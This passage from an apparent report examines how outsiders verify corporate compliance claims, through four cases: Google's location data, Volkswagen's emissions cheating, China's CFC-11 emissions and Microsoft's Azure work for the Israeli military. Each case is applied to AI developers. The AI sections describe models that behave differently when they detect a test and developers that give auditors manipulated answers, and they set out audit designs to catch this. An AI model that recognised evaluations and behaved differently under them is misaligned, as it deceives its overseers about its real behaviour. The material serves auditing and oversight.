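In December 2023 Google announced a different remedy in *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*. The company would store location history on the user's phone. Users could choose to keep a backup on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google could not read it. Google would also cut the default storage period from 18 months to three months for people turning the setting on.

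The move took about a year and a half. Google (2026) stated in a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court that by July 2025 it had deleted all the Location History on its servers or moved it to users' devices, and that it could no longer answer geofence warrants based on this data. The Court repeated the point in a footnote in June 2026 with the words "Google represents", reporting the company's statement without having checked it.

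The new claim is still much easier to refute than the old one. It applies to every place, so Google cannot blame a failure to recognise a clinic. One readable Location History record from its servers, dated after July 2025, would contradict it. Many people could also notice if the claim were false. Police forces that once received this data now get none, and if Google supplied it in even one prosecution, the defendant's lawyers could learn of it. Misleading the Supreme Court is also riskier for a company than writing a vague blog post.

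Users can see some effects of the change. According to Google's help page, edits to the history on one phone will not appear on a user's other devices, as one would expect if each phone keeps its own record. This is only weak confirmation, since Google could separate the phones' records and still keep a copy. Researchers who study what the app sends over the network might detect such a copy, but they could not easily tell what Google does with data it receives for other purposes.

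The new design also protects less than it may seem to. In *Google's Location Data Policy Update*, an analysis for EPIC, Geoghegan (2024) points out that police can still ask Google who searched for a particular address, and that mobile phone companies keep their own location records. The change also doesn't cover the searches that Accountable Tech found in all eight of its last tests.

### Deleted chats and training data

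AI developers' promises to delete conversations, or not to train models on them, are hard to verify for the same reason. A deleted chat disappears from the user's list, but the user cannot see whether a copy remains on the developer's servers, just as Google's history page did not show what remained on Google's. Conditions can also make the promise hard to refute. If a developer says it deletes chats "unless we need them for safety", an outsider who finds an old chat cannot tell whether the exception applied.

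Researchers could use a version of the test trip to check a promise not to train on chats. They could open new accounts, switch off the use of their chats for training, and type in invented facts that appear nowhere else, such as the birthplace of a fictional chemist. When the developer releases its next model, they could ask it where the chemist was born. A correct answer too specific to guess would be strong evidence that the developer broke its promise, provided the new model had no access to the old chats through a memory feature or a search tool.

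If the model failed to answer, that would mean little by itself, because models often don't retain a fact that appears only once in their training data. The researchers would also need a second set of accounts that permit training, with different invented facts, to provide the comparison that the clinic tests lacked. If the model could state many facts from the second set and none from the first, the setting would appear to work. If it could state none from either, the researchers would have waited months for a test that showed nothing.

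Google's eventual solution is harder for AI developers to copy. A phone can record its own position without help from a server, but most chatbots run on the developer's computers, which must process the user's words to reply. A developer that wanted to give up its access to chats would have to run the model on the user's device, or on servers built so that its staff cannot read what passes through them. Outsiders could then inspect the design, but if the model ran on servers, they would also need proof that the developer was running the design it had published.

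## Volkswagen's emissions recall: testing outside the laboratory

Google had no obvious way to distinguish Accountable Tech's test phones from anyone else's. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, carried software that could detect when a regulator was testing them. In the official US emissions test, the car drove a published sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory.

A manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model year in the United States, and another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. Both agencies limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The federal limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 grams per kilometre), and the manufacturer had to show in the laboratory that the car met it.

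### Three cars on Californian roads

Researchers at the European Commission had found that diesel cars in Europe exceeded their emissions limits on the road by an average factor of four to seven. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), members of the university's team, the award was only about $69,000.

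In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, labelled A, B and C. The EPA later identified A and B, the two Volkswagens, as a Jetta and a Passat. The team fitted each car with a portable Horiba analyser, which measured the exhaust gases continuously during the drive. They drove five routes, covering motorways, a mountain road and the streets of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. CARB's laboratory then ran the official test on A and B.

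| Car | Exhaust treatment | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores nitrogen oxides | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | Catalyst with urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C (another manufacturer) | Catalyst with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

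The team had ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The team had compared the portable analyser with CARB's instruments in the laboratory, so a faulty device was unlikely to explain the gap. They had also started every road test with a warm engine, which should have made the road emissions look lower, because the official test includes a cold start and cold starts normally produce more nitrogen oxides.

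The high emissions could still have had another innocent cause, because diesel exhaust treatment seemed to struggle with hills and congestion. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Even car C did badly in the mountains, and earlier research had shown that urea systems work poorly in slow city traffic. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars.

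A high reading on the road was also not illegal by itself, because US rules did not require cars to meet the limit there. The law prohibited a "defeat device", a part or program that weakens the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. Proving that Volkswagen had installed one required finding out why the emissions rose, which exhaust measurements could not show.

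### The recall and the retest

Much of what is known about events inside Volkswagen comes from the statement of facts the company accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department. Some employees learned of the results in March 2014. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and on 1 October employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems.

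On 2 December 2014 Volkswagen showed CARB its own measurements and proposed new engine software. CARB and the EPA agreed to a voluntary recall, but CARB warned that it would test the result and that Volkswagen would have to recall the cars again if emissions stayed high. The recall covered about 500,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen claimed that the recall fixed the high emissions on the road, among other things.

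CARB began its retest on 6 May 2015 with a 2012 model that used urea injection. With the recall software, the car emitted somewhat less on the road, but still far more than CARB expected. It now exceeded the limit on some official laboratory cycles.

CARB then designed its own test. It kept the car in the laboratory but repeatedly ran the second phase of the official test instead of the full published sequence. This still differed from the test that Volkswagen knew, but hills, traffic and weather could not explain the results, as they might have explained the gap found in the road tests. The new software injected more urea at the start, but too little to stop emissions from rising as the test went on, even though the catalyst was hot enough to work.

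CARB had completed its tests on only one car when it shared the results with Volkswagen on 8 July. Because cars of the same type received the same program, those results were more useful for judging the software than for estimating the emissions of 500,000 cars that differ in age and wear.

In a meeting with CARB on 19 August, a Volkswagen employee revealed, against supervisors' instructions, that some cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. The agencies made this public on 18 September in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, and CARB told the company that the recall had been ineffective.

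The software used readings such as speed and the position of the steering wheel to recognise the official test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software ran the full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

Volkswagen had also distributed a software update in about 2014 that it described to regulators and customers as an improvement. The update used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise emissions tests more reliably. It is unclear from the statement of facts whether this was the December recall. Either way, checking that the new software had been installed would not have revealed that it made the cars better at cheating on the tests.

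### Why it took a regulator

Thiruvengadam (2019), a co-author of the study, summarised each organisation's role on a slide: "ICCT initiated, WVU investigated, CARB 'carried the torch'". The ICCT could publish a discrepancy, but Volkswagen did not have to explain it. CARB could ask increasingly specific questions, and Volkswagen needed the agencies' approval to sell its 2016 diesels. According to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted the truth only once it was clear the agencies would withhold that approval.

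Even Volkswagen's admission established little about who had known what. Evidence of intent came from internal records and the criminal investigation. In 2006 an engineer warned colleagues in an email that a similar function from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was "pure" cycle-beating. Later that year a supervisor approved the defeat device and told staff, in substance, not to get caught. About 40 employees deleted thousands of documents shortly before the admission, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them.

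The power to withhold approval was not enough by itself to get accurate information about the larger 3.0-litre engines. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi, which had developed these engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

After the scandal broke, the agencies changed their tests. EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* records that on 25 September the agency announced it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks, and CARB told manufacturers that it would use enhanced procedures for diesels. On 2 November CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it had screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with a new approach that went beyond the standard test cycles. The EPA accused the company of a second violation the same day. Volkswagen denied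 it, but on 19 November Audi conceded that the 3.0-litre cars also had a defeat device.

### AI developers and the tests they can recognise

An AI developer can recognise a test more easily than Volkswagen could. Volkswagen had to detect tests from the car's sensor readings, whereas a developer can see each prompt and the account that sent it, and can adapt its model's answers to known testers or published prompts. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists answering an auditor's queries differently from regular traffic among the known ways to game an audit.

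Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, and this can happen without the developer planning it. A gap between test results and real use would therefore be weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than it was in Volkswagen's case, where engineers had to write software to create the gap. If no regulator has to approve the model, an outsider who finds such a gap may never learn its cause.

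Unpublished prompts are the closest equivalent to CARB's special laboratory cycle, but the developer receives them as soon as the tester sends them and can study them before a retest. Testers can write a large pool of prompts, use a random half before the announced change, and use all of them after it. If the chatbot passes the reused prompts but fails many of the new ones, the developer has probably corrected individual answers without fixing the general problem.

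Testers should also use ordinary accounts, opened by different people through the normal sign-up process. Sending the same prompts at the same time from a known research account would mirror the comparison between laboratory and road tests. Because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, testers would need to compare the ordinary accounts with one another to measure that variation.

Testing at random times helps catch a developer that runs a safeguard only when it expects to be tested. If a developer switched off a filter on one day in ten, tests on 20 randomly chosen days would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of those days. Spreading the prompts out also helps because a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before answering any (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025).

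Finally, testers can compare their results with samples of real use, such as donated chats or, as with Grok, publicly posted images. These outputs come from ordinary users, so there was no test to recognise. Since those users ask different questions from testers, researchers would have to compare similar requests or resend the users' prompts from a known test account.

### What an audit can establish if the company adapts

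*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) shows how to calculate the value of a second source of evidence. It considers a system that accepts or rejects people, under a rule that the acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group must be at least 80% of the rate for the other group. The company provides a special interface for the audit, where it may give different answers from those its users receive.

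They prove that if the auditor has only this interface, any manipulation that meets the 80% threshold is undetectable, however many queries the auditor sends. The company knows the queries and the rule, so if some set of answers would satisfy the rule, the company can give those answers. If no set would, every company would fail, and the test could not distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

The company may need to change only a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the number needed depends on the size of the smallest group in the audit. If that group has 50 members, each changed answer moves its acceptance rate by two percentage points, so ten changes could hide a 20-point gap.

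One possible defence is to hold the company to its earlier answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies audits in which a company may replace its model only with one that agrees with every answer it has already given. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite this line of work as showing that some models are harder to audit than others, and that choosing queries cleverly cannot make up for the difference.

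Their own remedy is a source that the company does not control, such as the decisions that ordinary users received. The auditor matches some of these with answers from the audit interface and counts the mismatches. Let q be the share of comparisons that would mismatch even if the company were honest, because the two sources do not correspond perfectly, and let γ be the share of answers that the company has altered. The chance that a comparison produces a mismatch is then

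γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

The first term covers altered answers that the comparison exposes, and the second covers honest answers that wrongly look inconsistent.

The researchers tried this on a standard dataset of census records, inferring people's sex from their names. The inference was right 94.2% of the time, so q was 5.8%. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, they detected manipulation 70% of the time.

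The chance of detection depends heavily on how many answers the company alters. In 127 comparisons with the same q, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches on average, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time. An auditor could treat 13 or more mismatches as a sign of manipulation. A company that altered one answer in ten would produce about 19 on average, and the auditor would catch it more than 90% of the time. If it altered one answer in twenty, the auditor would catch it only about half the time.

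All this requires a reliable value for q, the normal rate of mismatches, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor must not take that value from the company. A company that can exaggerate q can pass off its manipulation as noise, much as Volkswagen blamed driving patterns for its emissions. An AI developer would have a plausible excuse, since Wang and colleagues found large gaps between APIs and websites without any sign that the developers were gaming a test. Testers can avoid part of this problem by comparing accounts the developer knows are used for testing with ordinary accounts, using either the API for both or the website for both.

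The proofs concern yes-or-no decisions. Chatbots may answer the same prompt differently each time, which raises q and therefore the number of comparisons an auditor needs. The second source must also remain outside the developer's control. If the developer can identify the testers' ordinary accounts, it can adapt those answers too, and the auditor again has only one source.

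## China's crackdown on the banned gas CFC-11: air measurements and factory visits

Volkswagen's software could recognise an emissions test while it was running. The operators of a factory that secretly releases a long-lived gas cannot do the same, because scientists can measure the gas months later and thousands of kilometres away. Such measurements revealed that someone was still making CFC-11 after governments had reported that production had ended.

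CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a refrigerant and a "blowing agent", a gas used to make the bubbles in the stiff polyurethane foam that insulates refrigerators and buildings. It supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere, where chlorine destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has ratified, required production to end worldwide by 2010. Governments report their own production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam continued to leak the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as less gas remained in the foam.

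### The decline that slowed

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote sites around the world. They could calculate emissions without knowing where the gas came from, because whatever enters the air must either stay there or break down. If B is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, ΔB its change over a year and τ the average lifetime of the gas in years, then yearly emissions are

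E = ΔB + B/τ

CFC-11 has a lifetime of 57.5 years in the atmosphere, which means about 1.7% of the gas breaks down each year. Between 2002 and 2012 its concentration fell by about 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing roughly half the loss. By 2015–2017 it was falling about half as fast. The researchers estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

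According to the equation, the decline could also have slowed without any new emissions if winds had carried less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where it breaks down. Montzka and colleagues tested this with computer models that reproduced the actual weather of those years, and found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it.

Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the gas is emitted, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced this. Since 2013, autumn air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii had also contained more CFC-11 when they had high levels of certain industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The researchers found no such link in earlier samples.

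Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Unreported production was the better explanation, but the measurements did not identify the country or company responsible.

### What the foam makers admitted

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, sent undercover investigators to look for users of the gas. According to *In Depth* (2019), a report by the Chinese news organisation Caixin, they contacted 25 Chinese producers of foam and its ingredients through online trading platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. Staff at a factory in Hebei province said they received warnings of inspections and hid the materials.

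EIA's *Blowing It* (July 2018) concluded from talks with executives that the use of CFC-11 was common across the industry. Staff at several factories had told EIA that CFC-11 was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. Yang's *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (2024) summarises EIA's explanation for the timing. China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and had begun to phase out the main legal substitute in 2013, which raised the substitute's price.

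In June 2018, New York Times journalists reported similar evidence from Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong province (Buckley and Fountain, 2018, *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China*). Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory there, told them that manufacturers could choose a cheaper foaming agent or one that was better for the environment. He and many other small producers said they had used CFC-11 until recently.

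These admissions are more credible because they were against the speakers' interests, though a supplier may tell a potential customer what the customer wants to hear. EIA later had a laboratory test foam from three of the companies, and every sample contained CFC-11.

Estimating a national total from 18 companies is harder. EIA combined what the companies had said with market data and published an estimate of 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes of emissions a year. That range is far too precise for its sources, since companies that advertise online and answer a stranger's questions are not a random sample of a fragmented industry. EIA already knew the atmospheric study's figure of 13,000 tonnes when it made its estimate, so the closeness of the two figures is weaker support than an independent match would be.

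### Two stations downwind of China

A second paper in *Nature*, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, narrowed down the source in May 2019. It relied on frequent measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to detect individual plumes of pollution. The scientists explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that they used weather data to simulate how the plumes had travelled, then worked out which emissions on the ground would best match the readings.

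Four such models all showed the largest increase in Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations could not locate sources more precisely than a province. They also could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The origin of the rest of the increase was unknown, partly because few stations were close enough to other possible sources in Asia, Africa and South America.

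### China's objections and its inspections

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation praised the scientific work but denounced EIA's report as uncorroborated data from unreliable sources. It said the authorities had followed up on 19 companies EIA had named and had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine. Nine others were still under investigation, and one was awaiting test results. In 2019, when the atmospheric evidence also pointed to China, the environment ministry disputed that too, saying its own investigations had found no large-scale illegal use.

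Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, objected that foam releases its gas slowly, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would imply the use of tens of thousands of tonnes. Caixin assumed that a tenth of the gas escapes and put the figure at 70,000 tonnes, more than China's entire production quota for the legal substitute. But *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites industry estimates that 17% to 50% can escape during foam-making, plus 4% to 10% during production of the gas. At those rates, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require roughly 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes of production. That is still a large illegal trade, but the market could have absorbed it.

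By November 2018 China had acknowledged that its system for monitoring such gases was "extremely weak". Its account of the crackdown, which the UN Environment Programme circulated unedited as *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), lists inspections of 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. Inspectors tested products from 394 of them with portable detectors, and six companies paid fines totalling 1.4 million yuan. A second campaign in 2019 covered 656 companies, 37 of which had suspicious samples.

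The authorities also destroyed three secret production sites, one of them behind a seafood workshop. From June 2019 they sent inspectors to all 16 plants that generate carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product. This was sensible because 16 known plants are much easier to watch than thousands of small foam makers.

However, the three sites in the report held only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, less than 1% of the yearly increase that scientists had measured over eastern China. The inspectors may have arrived after most producers had stopped, or missed most of them. No one could tell which from their records, so the crackdown needed checking by other means.

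### The second change in the air

Montzka and colleagues used the same measurements to check whether emissions had fallen. They found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (standard deviation 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, which was back near the 2008–2012 average. Two independent networks recorded the change, and the gap in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres narrowed again. At Mauna Loa, other industrial gases still rose and fell together, but CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with them. The instruments were therefore still detecting pollution from eastern Asia, but it contained much less CFC-11.

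A companion analysis of the readings from Gosan and Hateruma estimated that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017. Montzka and colleagues attribute 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global decline to this drop. The pandemic cannot explain the drop, because emissions had fallen before the end of 2019.

It is less certain whether the inspections caused the decline. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. The national inspection campaign began only in August 2018, so some producers may have stopped before it, perhaps even before the first *Nature* paper appeared that May. Montzka and colleagues describe enforcement "in China and elsewhere" after 2017 as only the probable cause of the decline.

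A return to the old level also does not prove that all illegal production had ended. Without new production, emissions should have kept falling after 2012 as old foam had less gas left to leak. Montzka and colleagues estimate that emissions in 2019 were still 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they should have been, depending on how fast they would have fallen. Some of that excess may have come from foam that manufacturers had made illegally in earlier years, which will keep leaking after illegal production ends.

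### Why the check was possible

Outsiders could take these measurements without permission, and the producers could not stop them, because the gas had already escaped into the open air. Monitoring had begun in the 1970s, long before anyone suspected a violation, so scientists already had a baseline. They could repeat the test after the crackdown with the same instruments at the same sites.

But air measurements could not identify individual factories, and EIA's list of companies could not show whether the violations were big enough to matter to the ozone layer. China's objections exploited both gaps. It could treat the companies as unproven individual cases until scientists measured emissions across the region. It could also question the scientists' models, but less easily once foam from named companies had tested positive.

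The treaty provided a forum for both kinds of evidence. EIA handed out its report at a meeting where China had to respond in front of other governments. Japan warned there that it might be difficult to keep funding developing countries' transition at the same level if any of them were still producing the gas. UNEP records that China later committed to reporting its progress to the committee that manages the fund for this transition. Yet the treaty's own system, in which countries report their own production, had missed the violation, and Yang notes that one government called it alarming that outsiders had discovered it.

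The future of this monitoring is not secure. Work to assess possible sites for new regional stations was still under way when the parties met in November 2025, according to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, as reported in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

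### AI-generated material in public view

The closest AI equivalent to shared air is published material. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They predicted each word's 2024 frequency from the years before ChatGPT, then looked for words that were much more common than predicted, such as "delves". They concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

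As with CFC-11, a long public record supplied the baseline and no company had to cooperate. But the excess words show only that many authors used some language model, not which developer made it, so this method could not confirm that one company had changed its practices.

Under favourable conditions, a classifier can identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to distinguish text by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it was right 97.1% of the time. But every text in that test came from one of those five models. On the open internet, most text may come from people or other models, so even a small error rate would produce many false matches.

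Suppose a developer's model wrote 1% of the posts on a website, and a classifier recognises 97% of them but also attributes 3% of all other posts to the model. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 97 correctly and 297 wrongly, so about three out of four flagged posts would be errors. If the developer then halved its model's share of the posts, the number flagged would fall only from 394 to 347. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the error rates exactly, but those rates change with the kind of text and with every new model.

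A watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer adds to its model's output, can make attribution more reliable. But outsiders depend on the developer to add it and let them detect it, and users may be able to remove it. Attribution is simplest when a system publishes under its own name, as Grok did with the images that researchers counted on its public account.

Even correctly attributed material can mislead. An image made before the announced change but reposted afterwards is like gas leaking from old foam, so researchers need to know when it was made as well as when it was posted. A decline in public material may also mean that users have moved to private channels. Private chats and a company's internal use of a model rarely leave a public trace.

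For such hidden uses, EIA's approach is more promising than the scientists'. Investigators could contact companies that sell software to clinics and ask which model the software runs on and whether it recommends doses. A salesperson might exaggerate or not know, so the investigators would also have to try the software, much as EIA had the foam tested in a laboratory.

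## Microsoft's limits on use by Israeli military intelligence: leaked documents

In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some of its services. Outsiders could learn more only from the company, its customer or insiders willing to leak. Some Chinese foam makers told people posing as customers which gas they used, but an intelligence agency is less likely to disclose what it does, and its use of rented computers leaves no trace in the atmosphere for outsiders to measure.

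The services run on Azure, the cloud platform through which Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI tools such as translation. Customers accept a usage policy, and Microsoft says its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

### From "no evidence" to a partial confirmation

On 15 May 2025, after protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) stated that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. An internal team and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Reporting for the Associated Press, Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) highlighted Microsoft's acknowledgment in the same statement that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

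On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of the US National Security Agency, moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained a cache of internal Microsoft documents.

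The documents were most informative about quantities and plans. They suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, and that Unit 8200 intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure. They apparently did not state the project's purpose. Sources told the reporters that the files were intercepted calls, and three intelligence officers said the military had used the archive to plan air strikes.

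The reporters equated the 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, which illustrates the size of the store but does not measure the surveillance. The conversion implies a rate of 128 kilobits per second, roughly the quality of a music file and about ten times the rate mobile networks use for speech. It also assumes that all the data was audio, although +972 Magazine concedes that nobody could tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

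Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August to review the allegations. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. He said Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

| What the reporters described | Their evidence | Microsoft's position |
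|---|---|---|
| Military data on servers in the Netherlands | Leaked documents | Confirmed that the ministry used storage there |
| The data included intercepted calls | Insiders at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence | Did not examine the content |
| The military used the calls to plan air strikes | Three intelligence officers | Did not examine the content |
| Microsoft's leadership supported the project | Documents on a 2021 meeting, and insiders | Denied |

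Even the limited confirmation mattered, because after the August story the Israeli military had denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or ever had. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records seven weeks later.

It also changes how to read the May statement. The ministry's use of Dutch storage appeared in Microsoft's business records, which the first reviewers could presumably have consulted. They may have asked a narrower question, or not known where to look until the Guardian supplied what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". The statement "We found no evidence" is only as informative as the search behind it, about which Microsoft had said little.

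### What customer privacy hides

Smith wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content, out of respect for customer privacy. The review used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining. Microsoft had also conceded in May that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry runs on other companies' clouds.

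The privacy rule is defensible, because few hospitals or banks would rent storage from a company that opened their files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But it means Microsoft prohibits a use it has chosen not to look for directly. An AI developer that agrees not to keep a business customer's prompts is in much the same position.

A supplier can still see a good deal without opening any files. It must know how much storage a customer rents, where the servers are and how much data moves, at least for billing. This information revealed the Dutch storage. It can show that a customer's use is far larger than its stated purpose would require, but not what the files contain.

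Microsoft's headquarters could have made a sincere statement that was wrong, because staff may not have passed on everything they knew. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and that several governance managers had also left. The investigation included a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Globes relied largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment beyond its earlier announcement of the departure.

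### Where the data went

Microsoft may have disabled the services after the archive had already been moved. According to Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*, which quotes the Guardian, the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, and Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August story.

More leaked material supports this. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator and enclosed screenshots from Microsoft's internal systems. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports that, according to the council, the screenshots show that the transfer to Israel began on 7 August, one day after publication, and that Microsoft made it possible by raising the ministry's data transfer quotas. The council alleges that the transfer was complete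 before Microsoft opened its review on 15 August. Moving 8,000 terabytes in those eight days would have required an average of about 11.6 gigabytes per second, so it is plausible that the ministry needed higher quotas.

Microsoft did not dispute that its customer had moved data in August. It replied that customers own their data, that the customer chose to make the transfer, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the investigation. That may be true, since the investigation was never going to open the files. But the reply is a weaker answer to the council's other complaint, that European regulators lost the chance to seize or audit the files.

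In its full reply, printed in the Irish Examiner's *Human rights groups allege Microsoft Ireland's data processing on behalf of IDF*, Microsoft also said that the customer ended up storing its data with another provider. *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (The Decoder, 2026) recounts that, according to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 planned to use Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's final report cites only "public reporting" for the plan to use a competitor. No outsider appears to have established where the recordings are now.

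Microsoft probably did disable the subscriptions. It told the ministry, its employees and the public the same thing, and the ministry could easily have exposed a false statement. But Microsoft has not published a list of the subscriptions it closed, and no independent body has confirmed the closures. The closures also do not show that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft promised only to stop providing services for it, and a customer that can move its files to a competitor loses little more than time and money.

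### What continued

Microsoft never claimed to have ended its business with the Israeli military. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend any other work that contributed to abuses. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, still lists Azure and AI services, including translation, among those the company provides to the ministry. Globes reported that defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and that both sides wanted to renew Microsoft's contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

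Microsoft intended the summary to end the matter. Covington's findings had not changed since September 2025. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, a check on how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. The Decoder noted that the summary omitted the departures at Microsoft Israel. Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the review's factual findings, and the summary gives them in a few sentences. In December 2026 a coalition of legal groups was still demanding the full version, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

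That same week, new leaked records concerned a different system, Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app that Palestinians use to apply for permits to work, travel or get medical care. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate, and that Amnesty International's Security Lab had concluded from technical data that Microsoft's Dutch servers process the app's requests. The Israeli authority that runs the app calls it voluntary. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, for data protection reasons the company does not monitor customers' workloads.

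The finding does not contradict the September 2025 announcement, which covered only "specified" subscriptions, but it shows how little an outsider can learn from that word. The app is also easier to investigate than Unit 8200's archive of calls, because it runs on ordinary people's phones and researchers can observe which servers those phones contact.

### AI developers and the Pentagon

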